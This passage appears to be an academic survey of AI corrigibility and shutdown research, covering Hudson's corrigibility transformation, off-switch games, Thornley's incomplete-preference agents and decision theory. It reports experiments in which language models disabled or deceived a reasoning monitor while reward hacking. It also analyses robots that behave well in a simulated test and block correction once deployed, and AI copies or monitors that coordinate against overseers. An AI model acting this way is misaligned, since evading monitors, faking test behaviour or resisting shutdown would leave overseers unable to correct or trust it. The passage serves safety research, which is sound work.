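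The theorem assumes a known list of actions that create an agent. Hudson suggests that for now the list could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition of such actions but hopes that a trained system could learn the category from examples. Erring on the side of caution would reduce performance only slightly.

In an earlier post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson argued that subagents don't belong in the definition of corrigibility. Building an unstoppable successor would be catastrophic, but so would starting a nuclear war, and designers could discourage both by rewarding low-impact and reversible actions. On this view, the only part of corrigibility that an ordinary goal can't express is not resisting being changed. However, the safety of the transformed robot would then depend on a general method for avoiding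 irreversible harm, which Hudson agrees nobody has.

### Learning the forecasts

Outside toy problems, a system has to learn Q. Hudson uses an actor-critic design, in which one part of a network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward that will follow. The two parts share internal processing, so it is reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's own beliefs. A human could supply the predictions instead, as in a variant of MONA, but Hudson expects this to make the agent much less capable.

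When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the system can use one experience to train its predictions for both choices. But to learn what happens after it refuses an update, the system must sometimes refuse one. Hudson suggests letting "accept" take effect only with some probability, which rises during training, and conjectures that the share of refused updates could fall to zero.

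A reader of *defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that the method means running an agent that resists correction for many steps, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that training could start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the danger of training outside a simulation isn't specific to this method. The reader also doubted that trained models pursue their rewards at all. Hudson agreed that present models probably don't, but argued that the training would still help because it reinforces accepting updates with every action.

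The method can fail if the critic's forecasts are wrong. If the critic overrates blocking by slightly more than a point, the robot blocks. Training the critic for accuracy may also give it an incentive to mislead, because it can score better by steering the actor towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes to remove this incentive by having two critics compete in a zero-sum game.

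### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson compared five versions of an actor-critic agent in small simulated worlds. One had no safeguard, one received a small bonus for accepting an update, one received a large bonus, one could not refuse an update, and one had the transformed goal.

The first world adapts the off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. To reach a goal, the agent has to cross two tiles. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a button to disable that tile. Only one tile is a designated channel, whose signal the agent can refuse. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

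With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible when a signal comes only 90% of the time. No other version reached 10%. The agent that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, and in 80% when the undesignated tile was already off, just as the robot blocks when it has no other way to keep working. When neither tile could stop it, the transformed agent reached the goal every time. (All five had first practised on demonstrations of good routes, so this wasn't a test of learning from scratch.)

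In the second world, the agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, it will usually receive an update that makes it pick only ripe ones. The agent should therefore ignore the supervision and accept the update when it comes.

| Version | Updated, fruit plentiful | Updated, fruit scarce |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5% | 5% |
| Small bonus | 5% | 5% |
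| Large bonus | 96% | 74% |
| Cannot refuse | 30% | 65% |
| Transformed goal | 98% | 95% |

The agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, so it picked fewer ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, the large bonus worked almost as well as the transformation, but it led the agent to pass up ripe fruit next to it and look for supervised fruit so that it could get updated. In the shutdown world, the best policy for a large bonus would have been to keep stepping back onto the tile until a signal came, but the agents didn't learn to do this. The experiments show that a small network can learn the transformed goal. However, Hudson defined the designated signals exactly and the agents had few ways to interfere with them, and these conditions would be the hardest to reproduce elsewhere.

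### A test on language models

The 2026 revision adds an experiment with the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told the model to pass the tests by exploiting them, which is a form of reward hacking, and said that a monitor would read its reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected this intention.

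Hudson used three prompts. The baseline gave the model the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The second kept that goal and added an option to disable the monitor. The third kept the option but gave the model a transformed goal of thinking and acting as though it would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it.

| Average over the three models | Baseline | Can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
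|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabling the monitor | Not offered | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Attempts to obscure reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models kept pursuing their assigned task and almost entirely stopped resisting oversight. A separate monitor model detected nearly all the reward hacking under every prompt, so the attempts to hide it weren't succeeding anyway.

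The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the third prompt included an instruction not to disable the monitor. Hudson didn't test the original goal with only that instruction added, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the transformation and how much from ordinary obedience. The fall in obscured reasoning is more interesting because the prompt included no direct instruction against it, but it comes almost entirely from Kimi-K2.5, which obscured its reasoning 42% of the time at baseline, while neither of the other models exceeded 4%.

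The middle column also fits the theory poorly. A model that can disable the monitor without penalty should have no reason to evade it in other ways, yet Kimi-K2.5 tried to obscure its reasoning slightly more often (47%) when it had that option. The models seem to have followed the description of a goal more than they calculated what would serve it.

A prompt can show that models understand the transformed goal and can act on it, but not that training on the transformed reward would instil that goal or that the behaviour would last under pressure. The prompt's wording and placement also matter. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, cites a finding by Schlatter and colleagues that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Hudson expects applying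 the transformation in training to give more robust results, but Hudson's paper doesn't test this on language models.

### Blocking that costs nothing

The transformation discourages blocking only because blocking wastes effort. If hiding a mistake takes no effort, the robot scores 10 + δ whether it hides the mistake or not. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and concludes that designers must ensure that disrupting the designated channels takes effort.

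Blocking a correction can also raise the task reward. If cutting the wire from the shutdown button raises it from 10 to 10.2, the transformed robot cuts the wire and scores 10.2 + δ. It would still accept every update, but none can reach it. Its goal also remains corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the robot would have cut the wire even if requests had no effect. Hudson recognises that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect and looks to separate work on cautious agents for a remedy.

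Hudson would protect the correction channels by having many of them, such as several shutdown buttons, a spoken code phrase, a time limit, and a switch that triggers when something disrupts the other channels. Designers also have to decide who may use the channels, since whoever controls one can redirect the agent to serve their own interests. They can't designate every way of stopping the agent as a channel, because an agent that never minded being stopped would be easy for an adversary to manipulate and might behave recklessly.

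The agent still has its ordinary reasons to resist any correction channel that designers leave out. Hudson thinks this matters less if the agent expects people to try the designated channels first, since they would then have no need for others. But the reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused a request, and people may well cut a robot's power after it refuses them. As with causal indifference, blocking becomes the better choice once more than about 24% of attempts to cut the power succeed.

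Hudson suggests that the forecast could also condition on the refusal succeeding. That removes this incentive but brings back a little of the reasoning behind the rigged button. If the robot could arrange for people to stop it, despite a refusal, exactly when the hidden state was bad, then a successful refusal would indicate a good state. Rigging would again score 9, compared with 5. Hudson expects refusals to succeed nearly always, which would make the conditioning harmless, but only if this holds whatever the robot does.

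### An overseer who doesn't know when to ask

Until an update arrives, the transformed agent pursues its original goal as hard as before. Hudson gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is partway through a takeover, but which willingly halts when someone says "please stop". This helps only if someone notices the problem in time to tell the AI to stop.

The robot that earns 10 when it writes fault reports and 10.5 when it skips them will skip them, for a score of 10.5 + δ. The transformation supplies obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. Hudson says that designers can address the other two, vigilance and caution, in the goal they start with, before transforming it. In this case, a reward of more than 0.5 for the reports would be enough to make the robot write them. More generally, the designers would have to know beforehand what their overseers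 need to hear, and the agent would weigh the reward for reporting it against everything else it is rewarded for.

Hudson also wanted to leave the avoidance of manipulation to the agent's ordinary goal. A reader of *Simplifying Corrigibility* asked how, if that goal only ranks states of the world, anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson answered that manipulating the programmers would have drastic and permanent effects, so a preference for low-impact, reversible actions should discourage it. He conceded that the tools for building such a preference don't yet exist.

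## Deference through uncertainty or incomplete preferences

The designs described so far make the robot indifferent to the human's instruction by changing its rewards or the model it uses to plan. Two other approaches leave its causal model unchanged. One makes the robot uncertain about what the human wants, so a request to stop gives it useful information. The other gives it no preference between operating for a short time and operating for a long time.

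Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that we should expect agents to resist correction, because the human power to override an agent lowers its chances of reaching almost any goal and so gives it a reason to weaken that power. The argument assumes that the agent's goal is settled, meaning that the agent sees an override neither as evidence about the goal nor as a correction of its own mistakes. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Each approach in this section drops one of these assumptions. An agent that is uncertain what people want has no settled goal, and Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with deliberately incomplete preferences.

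### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot moves first and has three options: it can take the action it is considering without consulting the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The game is an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine serves a person whose goals it has to learn from what she does.

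Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which case she is in and never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected loss she prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does better by bypassing her, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good. This result depends on the human's request to switch off being linked to the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of that value, waiting to take an action with an expected value of 2 would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the robot would protect itself from lightning.

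A human who makes mistakes weakens the link. If she gives the wrong answer at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The value of waiting falls to 2, the same as acting at once, when e = 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot therefore waits only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

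Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how sharply she distinguishes better actions from worse ones. A correction is any answer that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting for her answer when it is uncertain and she is discerning, but loses when she often overrides a guess it has good reason to trust. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

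Making a robot more uncertain can strengthen its incentive to wait but also make it less useful, so a designer can't simply maximize uncertainty. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy reading of the human's preferences, it produced the most value if its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

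### When the robot stops listening

The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. A robot that is 60% sure of its action defers to a human who errs 2% of the time. Once it is 99% sure, it overrules her. An article on Arbital that Carey and Everitt cite calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot really is right 99% of the time, it serves her better by acting, but an off switch is meant for cases in which the robot's confidence is misplaced.

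According to Carey and Everitt, Milli and colleagues found in 2017 that CIRL agents may ignore the instructions of a less rational human, and Carey found in 2018 that they may also ignore instructions if they start with an inaccurate prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence).

The trouble with a bad prior is easy to reproduce. Suppose the designers mistakenly make the robot 99.9% sure that its action is good, and it knows that the human errs 1% of the time. After she asks it to stop, the chance that the action is good is

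(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 91%.

If the robot can still choose whether to obey, it carries on. A second request would stop it if her mistakes were independent of each other. If the designers had given the bad case a probability of 0, no number of requests would stop it.

A robot may also have sources of information other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might disable its switch, learn what it needs from one of those sources and then decide. For example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If the robot could run a perfect test of its own, and expected 5.5 after subtracting 0.5 for running it, it would have a reason to keep her from interrupting the test.

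Asking may also carry a penalty. In our example, the robot stops asking an infallible human once the penalty for a question exceeds 4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes such a penalty in its payoffs. If the robot is certain what a rational human prefers, any penalty makes deferring worse than the robot's best alternative. The same model allows for a human who can't rank two options with similar values, in which case the robot would learn little from her answer.

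The theorem also assumes that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a standard result that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. Agents that don't maximise expected utility may treat information differently. A robot that judged each option by its worst possible outcome would switch itself off if the human had any chance of making a mistake, because acting and waiting could then both end in −10. Thorstad refers readers to Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) for further objections to the off-switch argument.

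### Private information

So far the human has known at least as much as the robot about whether to proceed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals as the AI, but each sees something the other doesn't.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

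| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth +2, so she agrees. Her average payoff across the two versions is 1.

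They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the AI asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and it gives her no chance to refuse in half the cases.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss. It therefore seems that a better-informed human should receive more questions. A variant of the game shows that this can fail. There are three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, A and B:

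| Operating system | Value of running type A | Value of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always asking, which yields an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, always asking would yield 7/6, but running type A without asking and asking only about type B yields 4/3, because she can then block the use of type B worth −5 and allow all the others. Her extra knowledge makes a question about type B more valuable, but the AI can signal that its question is about type B only by not asking about type A.

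Giving the AI less information or a larger set of possible messages can also make it defer less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message turns an AI that always defers into one that almost never does. If the AI can report everything it sees, however, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers.

These results also hold for a human who draws no conclusion from being asked. Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff she shares with the AI, so an AI that could choose what she sees might keep her less informed for her own benefit.

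The AI in these games is aligned with the human, and it bypasses her because doing so gives her more of what she wants, on average, than asking would. But she loses control, which matters if someone has described her preferences or the situation incorrectly.

### When a CIRL agent stops at the right time

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever the human's information favours stopping, whether or not she asks:

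1. The agent can work out the human's values from its observations before it decides whether to stop.
2. It controls its own shutdown.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The agent knows everything that the human observes, apart from the values themselves.

An agent that knows a well-informed human's values and observations can predict what she would say and act accordingly. Carey and Everitt's earlier result, that shutdown alignment can bring weak shutdown instructability, requires an agent that stays unsure whether shutdown is better. But an agent that knows the human's values and observations is usually sure, so the conditions for the two results are hard to meet together. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

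Their counterexample has an operator who wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The agent can manipulate her before she reports her preference. It believes that manipulation shifts her report by one place, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. It gains slightly by manipulating her and can correct for the shift afterwards, so it expects a utility of more than 2/3. If she is immune to manipulation, her report is accurate and the agent's correction makes it wrong. Her expected utility is then −2/3, and she would have been better off shutting the agent down. An agent that left her alone and followed her report would have got a utility of 2/3 with either kind of operator.

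### Thornley's theorems

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to want the human's verdict. Thornley started instead by asking which features of an agent's preferences make it care about the verdict at all. In his setting, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its action changes only the probability of a press, not what follows from one. The theorem that Thorstad disputes is the first of three, and it has six premises:

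- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
- It doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, apart from the results.
- Moving probability between prospects that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
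- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A and a smaller chance of B.

Given these premises, the agent reliably influences the button to get whichever prospect it prefers. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore either violate a premise or have no preference between the two prospects.

The second theorem shows how rarely an ordinary agent can lack a preference. It keeps the first premise and transitivity, and adds completeness. If such an agent has no preference between two prospects, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. Suppose such an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and within each length it prefers to discover more. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. In the other 30, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

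The fixed bonus for shutting down needed such careful tuning because no single bonus can make a robot with complete preferences indifferent between shutting down and continuing at two different rewards. If the robot is indifferent between shutting down and continuing for a reward of 10, it must prefer shutting down to continuing for 9.

The third theorem concerns agents that will give up something now for more later, as any useful agent must. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options, and that only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter. Such an agent will sometimes make sacrifices to influence the button, and a more patient agent will make larger ones. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after a day of discovering nothing. It then prefers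 discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow before shutting down to discovering 50 facts today and shutting down immediately afterwards, so it would give up all 50 of today's facts to delay the press.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley responds by giving up completeness. He proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. The robot would prefer continuing for 10 points to continuing for 9, but would have no preference between shutting down and either of them. This differs from indifference because adding a point to one side would break an exact tie but would not create a preference where one is missing.

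The restriction doesn't by itself settle the choice between working and blocking, because each gives the robot a mixture of short and long lives, and the robot has preferences only between lives of equal length. One natural rule is to compare the mixtures one length at a time. Working and blocking both yield 0 if a request comes, but working yields 10 and blocking 9 if no request comes, so the robot works.

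Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins for a limited number of steps, and could reach a button that extended the game. A special reward encouraged them to vary how long the game lasted while still playing well. The researchers used two scores:

- Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely.
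- Usefulness compares the coins collected at each length with the most that any policy could expect to collect at that length, then averages over the lengths the agent actually produces.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both, which is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the pattern in small grids. The result does not show whether the agents would keep the pattern when an opportunity to avoid shutdown looked different from anything in training.

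The scores would also make poor goals if an agent learned to pursue them directly. Suppose people ask for shutdown 10% of the time when the robot works, and 50% of the time when it provokes them. Working scores 0.47 for Neutrality and provoking scores 1, the maximum, so the robot would have a reason to provoke a request. Usefulness would reward rigging the button, as the utility-indifferent robot did, because among long lives rigging again earns 9 and leaving the button alone earns 5. An agent with no preference about length need not make either mistake, but these scores would not penalise it for doing so.

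### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. When a human makes that request, it changes what the agent should believe about continuing. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 by continuing, with a 0.01% risk of a catastrophe that it values at −10,000. Continuing is worth about 9. If an emphatic request raises the agent's estimate of the risk to 1%, continuing is worth about −90, and the agent now prefers to be shut down. It can have this preference while satisfying all six of the theorem's premises, including indifference to tampering.

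This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it likewise requires that the catastrophe be bad by the agent's own standards and that the agent trust the person who warns of it. An agent that cares only about paperclips would learn from the request only that someone was about to stop it.

Thorstad also disagrees with Thornley about training. Thornley doubts that developers could train a reliable aversion to tampering, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods they tested, or might drop the aversion when the stakes were high enough. Thorstad says that developers need to instil this aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. This argument is again less persuasive for someone designing an off switch, who has to plan for an agent with that disposition.

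His other objection is that agents with no preference about length perform badly. He compares them to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, an agent that does as well as possible at each length ignores the benefit of extending the game. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button to extend the game and collects 100. The neutral agent chooses between the lengths at random and averages 50.5, yet both get the highest possible Usefulness score. The loss grows without limit as the prize in the long game increases.

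Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. How much this difference matters depends on who should control the length. An owner wants the agent to take an extra hour if it needs one to finish a job, rather than choose at random, but the design is meant to make the agent give up an hour it could gain by evading the owner. The agent's preferences don't distinguish these cases, so the designers would have to define length by the time of shutdown alone.

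### What each approach secures

A robot that is unsure of the human's utility obeys as long as her request changes its best guess about what to do. This isn't full obedience by Carey and Everitt's definition, which covers every request. But the robot has a reason to support her vigilance, which the indifference methods don't provide. In the earlier example of the concealed fault, the human's expected utility was 5 if she could see faults and 1 if the robot hid most of them, so a robot that maximises her utility doesn't hide them. In Garber and colleagues' games, however, the same robot may act without asking her. Caution is part of the off-switch game only because shutdown is worth 0 by definition. Outside the game, a helpful robot could become as hard to switch off as the one wired into a hospital's power supply.

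Incomplete preferences guarantee less. The robot has no preference for avoiding a request that directly cuts its power, but if it must choose whether to obey, it has no preference for obeying either and might choose at random. The design also gives it no reason to keep the human vigilant or to be cautious. It will skip its fault reports to earn a reward of 10.5 instead of 10, and delegate to a subagent that nobody can stop for a reward of 11, because it prefers the higher reward when comparing lives of the same length.

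Nayebi's ranked utilities put waiting for the human above the task, however confident the robot is. In our example, if the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. Nayebi's robot still waits, so the human gets 1 point less on average. It also stops when the designers have given it a bad prior, whereas the uncertain robot carries on because it is still 91% sure.

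## What different decision theories take an action to influence

A robot comparing working with blocking has to suppose that it blocks, even if it is going to work. Its decision theory determines which facts it holds fixed when it supposes an action and which it lets vary with the action. Many designs for removing an agent's influence on its overseer remove a causal arrow and assume that the agent counts nothing else as influence. Hudson named this assumption as one of the main limits of the corrigibility transformation.

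### Three ways to suppose an action

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of earlier cases has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence. It holds fixed only what it has observed and updates its beliefs about everything else, including the action's causes. If it takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so that choice is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

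Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention and holds fixed everything that the action doesn't cause. The predictor filled the box before the agent chose, so the chance q that it contains the million is the same either way. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both, whatever q is.

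Under functional decision theory, an agent supposes that its decision procedure gives a different output everywhere, including wherever somebody else runs or predicts it. It holds fixed only what doesn't depend on that procedure. Because the prediction depends on it, taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

The evidential and functional agents agree here, but they take different correlations into account. An evidential agent uses any correlation between its action and the outcome, as Mr Jones did when his records made leaving the sprinkler off look harmless. A functional agent uses only the correlations that its own decision procedure produces.

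### Drawing the difference

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to draw all three theories on one diagram. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability distribution given its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃.

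In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision D and the prediction P to the utility U. The rule D̃ has an arrow to D. It also has an arrow to the mechanism of P, because an accurate predictor responds to the rule the agent follows. The three theories then calculate:

- evidential: E[U | D = d, observations]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- functional: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

When the agent conditions on D, it learns about its rule, and therefore about the prediction. When it intervenes on D, it cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the action carries no information about the prediction. When it intervenes on D̃, the change affects the utility through both the decision and the prediction.

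The functional formula also leaves out the agent's observations, which matters if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing the million there. An evidential agent that sees the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, because its action is no longer evidence about the contents. It therefore takes both boxes, as the causal agent does. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so either agent wins $11,000 on average. An agent that had bound itself in advance to take only the million whenever it saw it would average $990,010. The functional agent gets the same result without binding itself, because it chooses its whole rule as if it had not yet looked. This is called updatelessness.

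A third problem separates updatelessness from the functional agent's idea of causation. Two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Changing one agent's rule could mean changing how one machine runs the code, which doesn't affect the other agent, or changing what the code outputs everywhere, which does. MacDermott and colleagues call the first reading physical and the second logical.

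| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Causal and updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The logical reading has a serious gap, because nobody knows what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a program's output everywhere at once. An evidential agent can learn its probabilities by watching similar agents make the same choice, and a causal agent can learn from experiments that assign actions at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues think that learning the effects of changing a program's output would require a formal theory of logical causation. They suggest that an updateless version of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate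 substitute, since it needs only observed associations and seems to disagree with the functional theory only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined.

Mechanised graphs can also represent a human who responds to the robot's decision rule instead of its action, which the ordinary robot diagram can't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses these graphs to model several decision-makers. An arrow runs from a variable's mechanism to a player's decision rule exactly when the player's best rule depends on that mechanism. The human's response would appear as an arrow from the robot's rule to hers.

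### An overseer who tests a copy

Suppose the overseer runs a copy of the robot in a simulation before deciding whether to deploy the robot. The copy receives the same inputs that a deployed robot would, including the news that she has deployed it. She watches the copy and judges correctly 90% of the time whether it works or blocks. She deploys the robot if she thinks the copy worked and scraps it otherwise. A scrapped robot gets 0. A deployed one gets 5 on average for working and 8.1 for blocking, as in the original example.

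By the time a deployed robot acts, the overseer has already given her verdict. No arrow runs from the robot's action to the verdict, so the path test finds no incentive to control it, and a designer has no arrow to delete. A causal robot that takes itself to be the deployed one blocks, because blocking yields 8.1 and not blocking yields 5. An evidential robot also blocks, since it has already learned the verdict. The copy also blocks in the simulation, and the overseer usually catches it.

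A robot that uses functional decision theory compares rules instead. Its rule determines what the copy does, the copy's behaviour affects the verdict, and the verdict affects the robot's reward.

| Decision rule | Chance of deployment | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Always block | 0.1 | 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81 |
| Work in the simulation, block once deployed | 0.9 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |

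If the robot can't recognise the simulation, it can choose only between the first two rules, and it chooses to work. This is good behaviour, but the robot chooses it for its effect on the overseer's verdict. If the robot can recognise the simulation, it chooses the third rule, passes the test and then blocks.

The path test can miss this because its proofs concern causal agents. MacDermott and colleagues say that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives, and they propose analysing them with mechanised graphs. In this case, the graph shows that setting the verdict to "deploy" closes every route through it, whereas deleting an arrow from the deployed robot's action would leave the route through the copy open. With the verdict set this way, blocking is worth 8.1 and working is worth 5, so a robot that can't recognise the simulation blocks there and reveals what it would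 do.

This repair requires designers to know every variable through which the program could affect its own oversight. For instance, if another copy of the program monitors the deployed robot, fixing the first verdict leaves the link between the robot and its monitor in place. Proposals to have AI systems monitor one another often rely on each system exposing the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason about their similarity could instead cooperate against the overseer, as the twins do in the prisoner's dilemma.

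Agents needn't be exact copies for one's choice to be evidence about another's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Such an agent reasons evidentially, treating its choice as evidence about similar agents, including those built on the same base model. They prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true world, it converges to approximately the best policy given its own beliefs, and those beliefs can include a correlation between its choices and other agents'. A monitor and a worker built on the same base model could therefore coordinate without exchanging a message.

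### Deals between copies

Making an agent short-sighted doesn't prevent this kind of coordination. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* describes an agent that cares only about the current episode and can press a button that gives it 1 now but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted causal agent presses the button because it doesn't care about later episodes.

But the agent also had a predecessor, which ran the same program. If the program presses the button, the predecessor pressed it too, and the agent's total is 1 − 10 = −9. If the program refrains, the total is 0. An agent that counts its predecessor's choice as linked to its own therefore refrains, even if it doesn't care about the future. Xu and Hubinger use the button as a model of deception, in which a system gives up reward now so that it or its successors get more later.

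An agent's uncertainty about its own position can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. It should refrain from pressing if it puts the chance of being past step 1,000 above 10%. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know whether it is in a test may behave well in case it is.

Copies of an oracle could make a deal too. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose two copies answer different questions, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it. Each copy can add a passage that persuades readers to make the answer to the other copy's question easier to predict. Adding the passage lowers the writer's accuracy score by 1 and, if people read it, raises the other copy's score by 5.

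Consider a copy whose answer has been erased. Its own passage has cost it 1 and brought it nothing, so a causal oracle leaves the passage out. For an oracle that expects its copy to do whatever it does, including the passage is worth 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95. Both copies then try to manipulate their readers, even though the erasure scheme removes each one's direct reason to do so. (Xu and Hubinger point to work by Armstrong on making oracles refuse such deals.)

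Some researchers conclude that safety might benefit from a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against its copies, take both of Newcomb's boxes, never doubt which agent it was, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets the first two conditions but fails the last. A causal agent that expected to face predictors would do better by becoming an agent that one-boxes, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

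### Cutting every link to other agents

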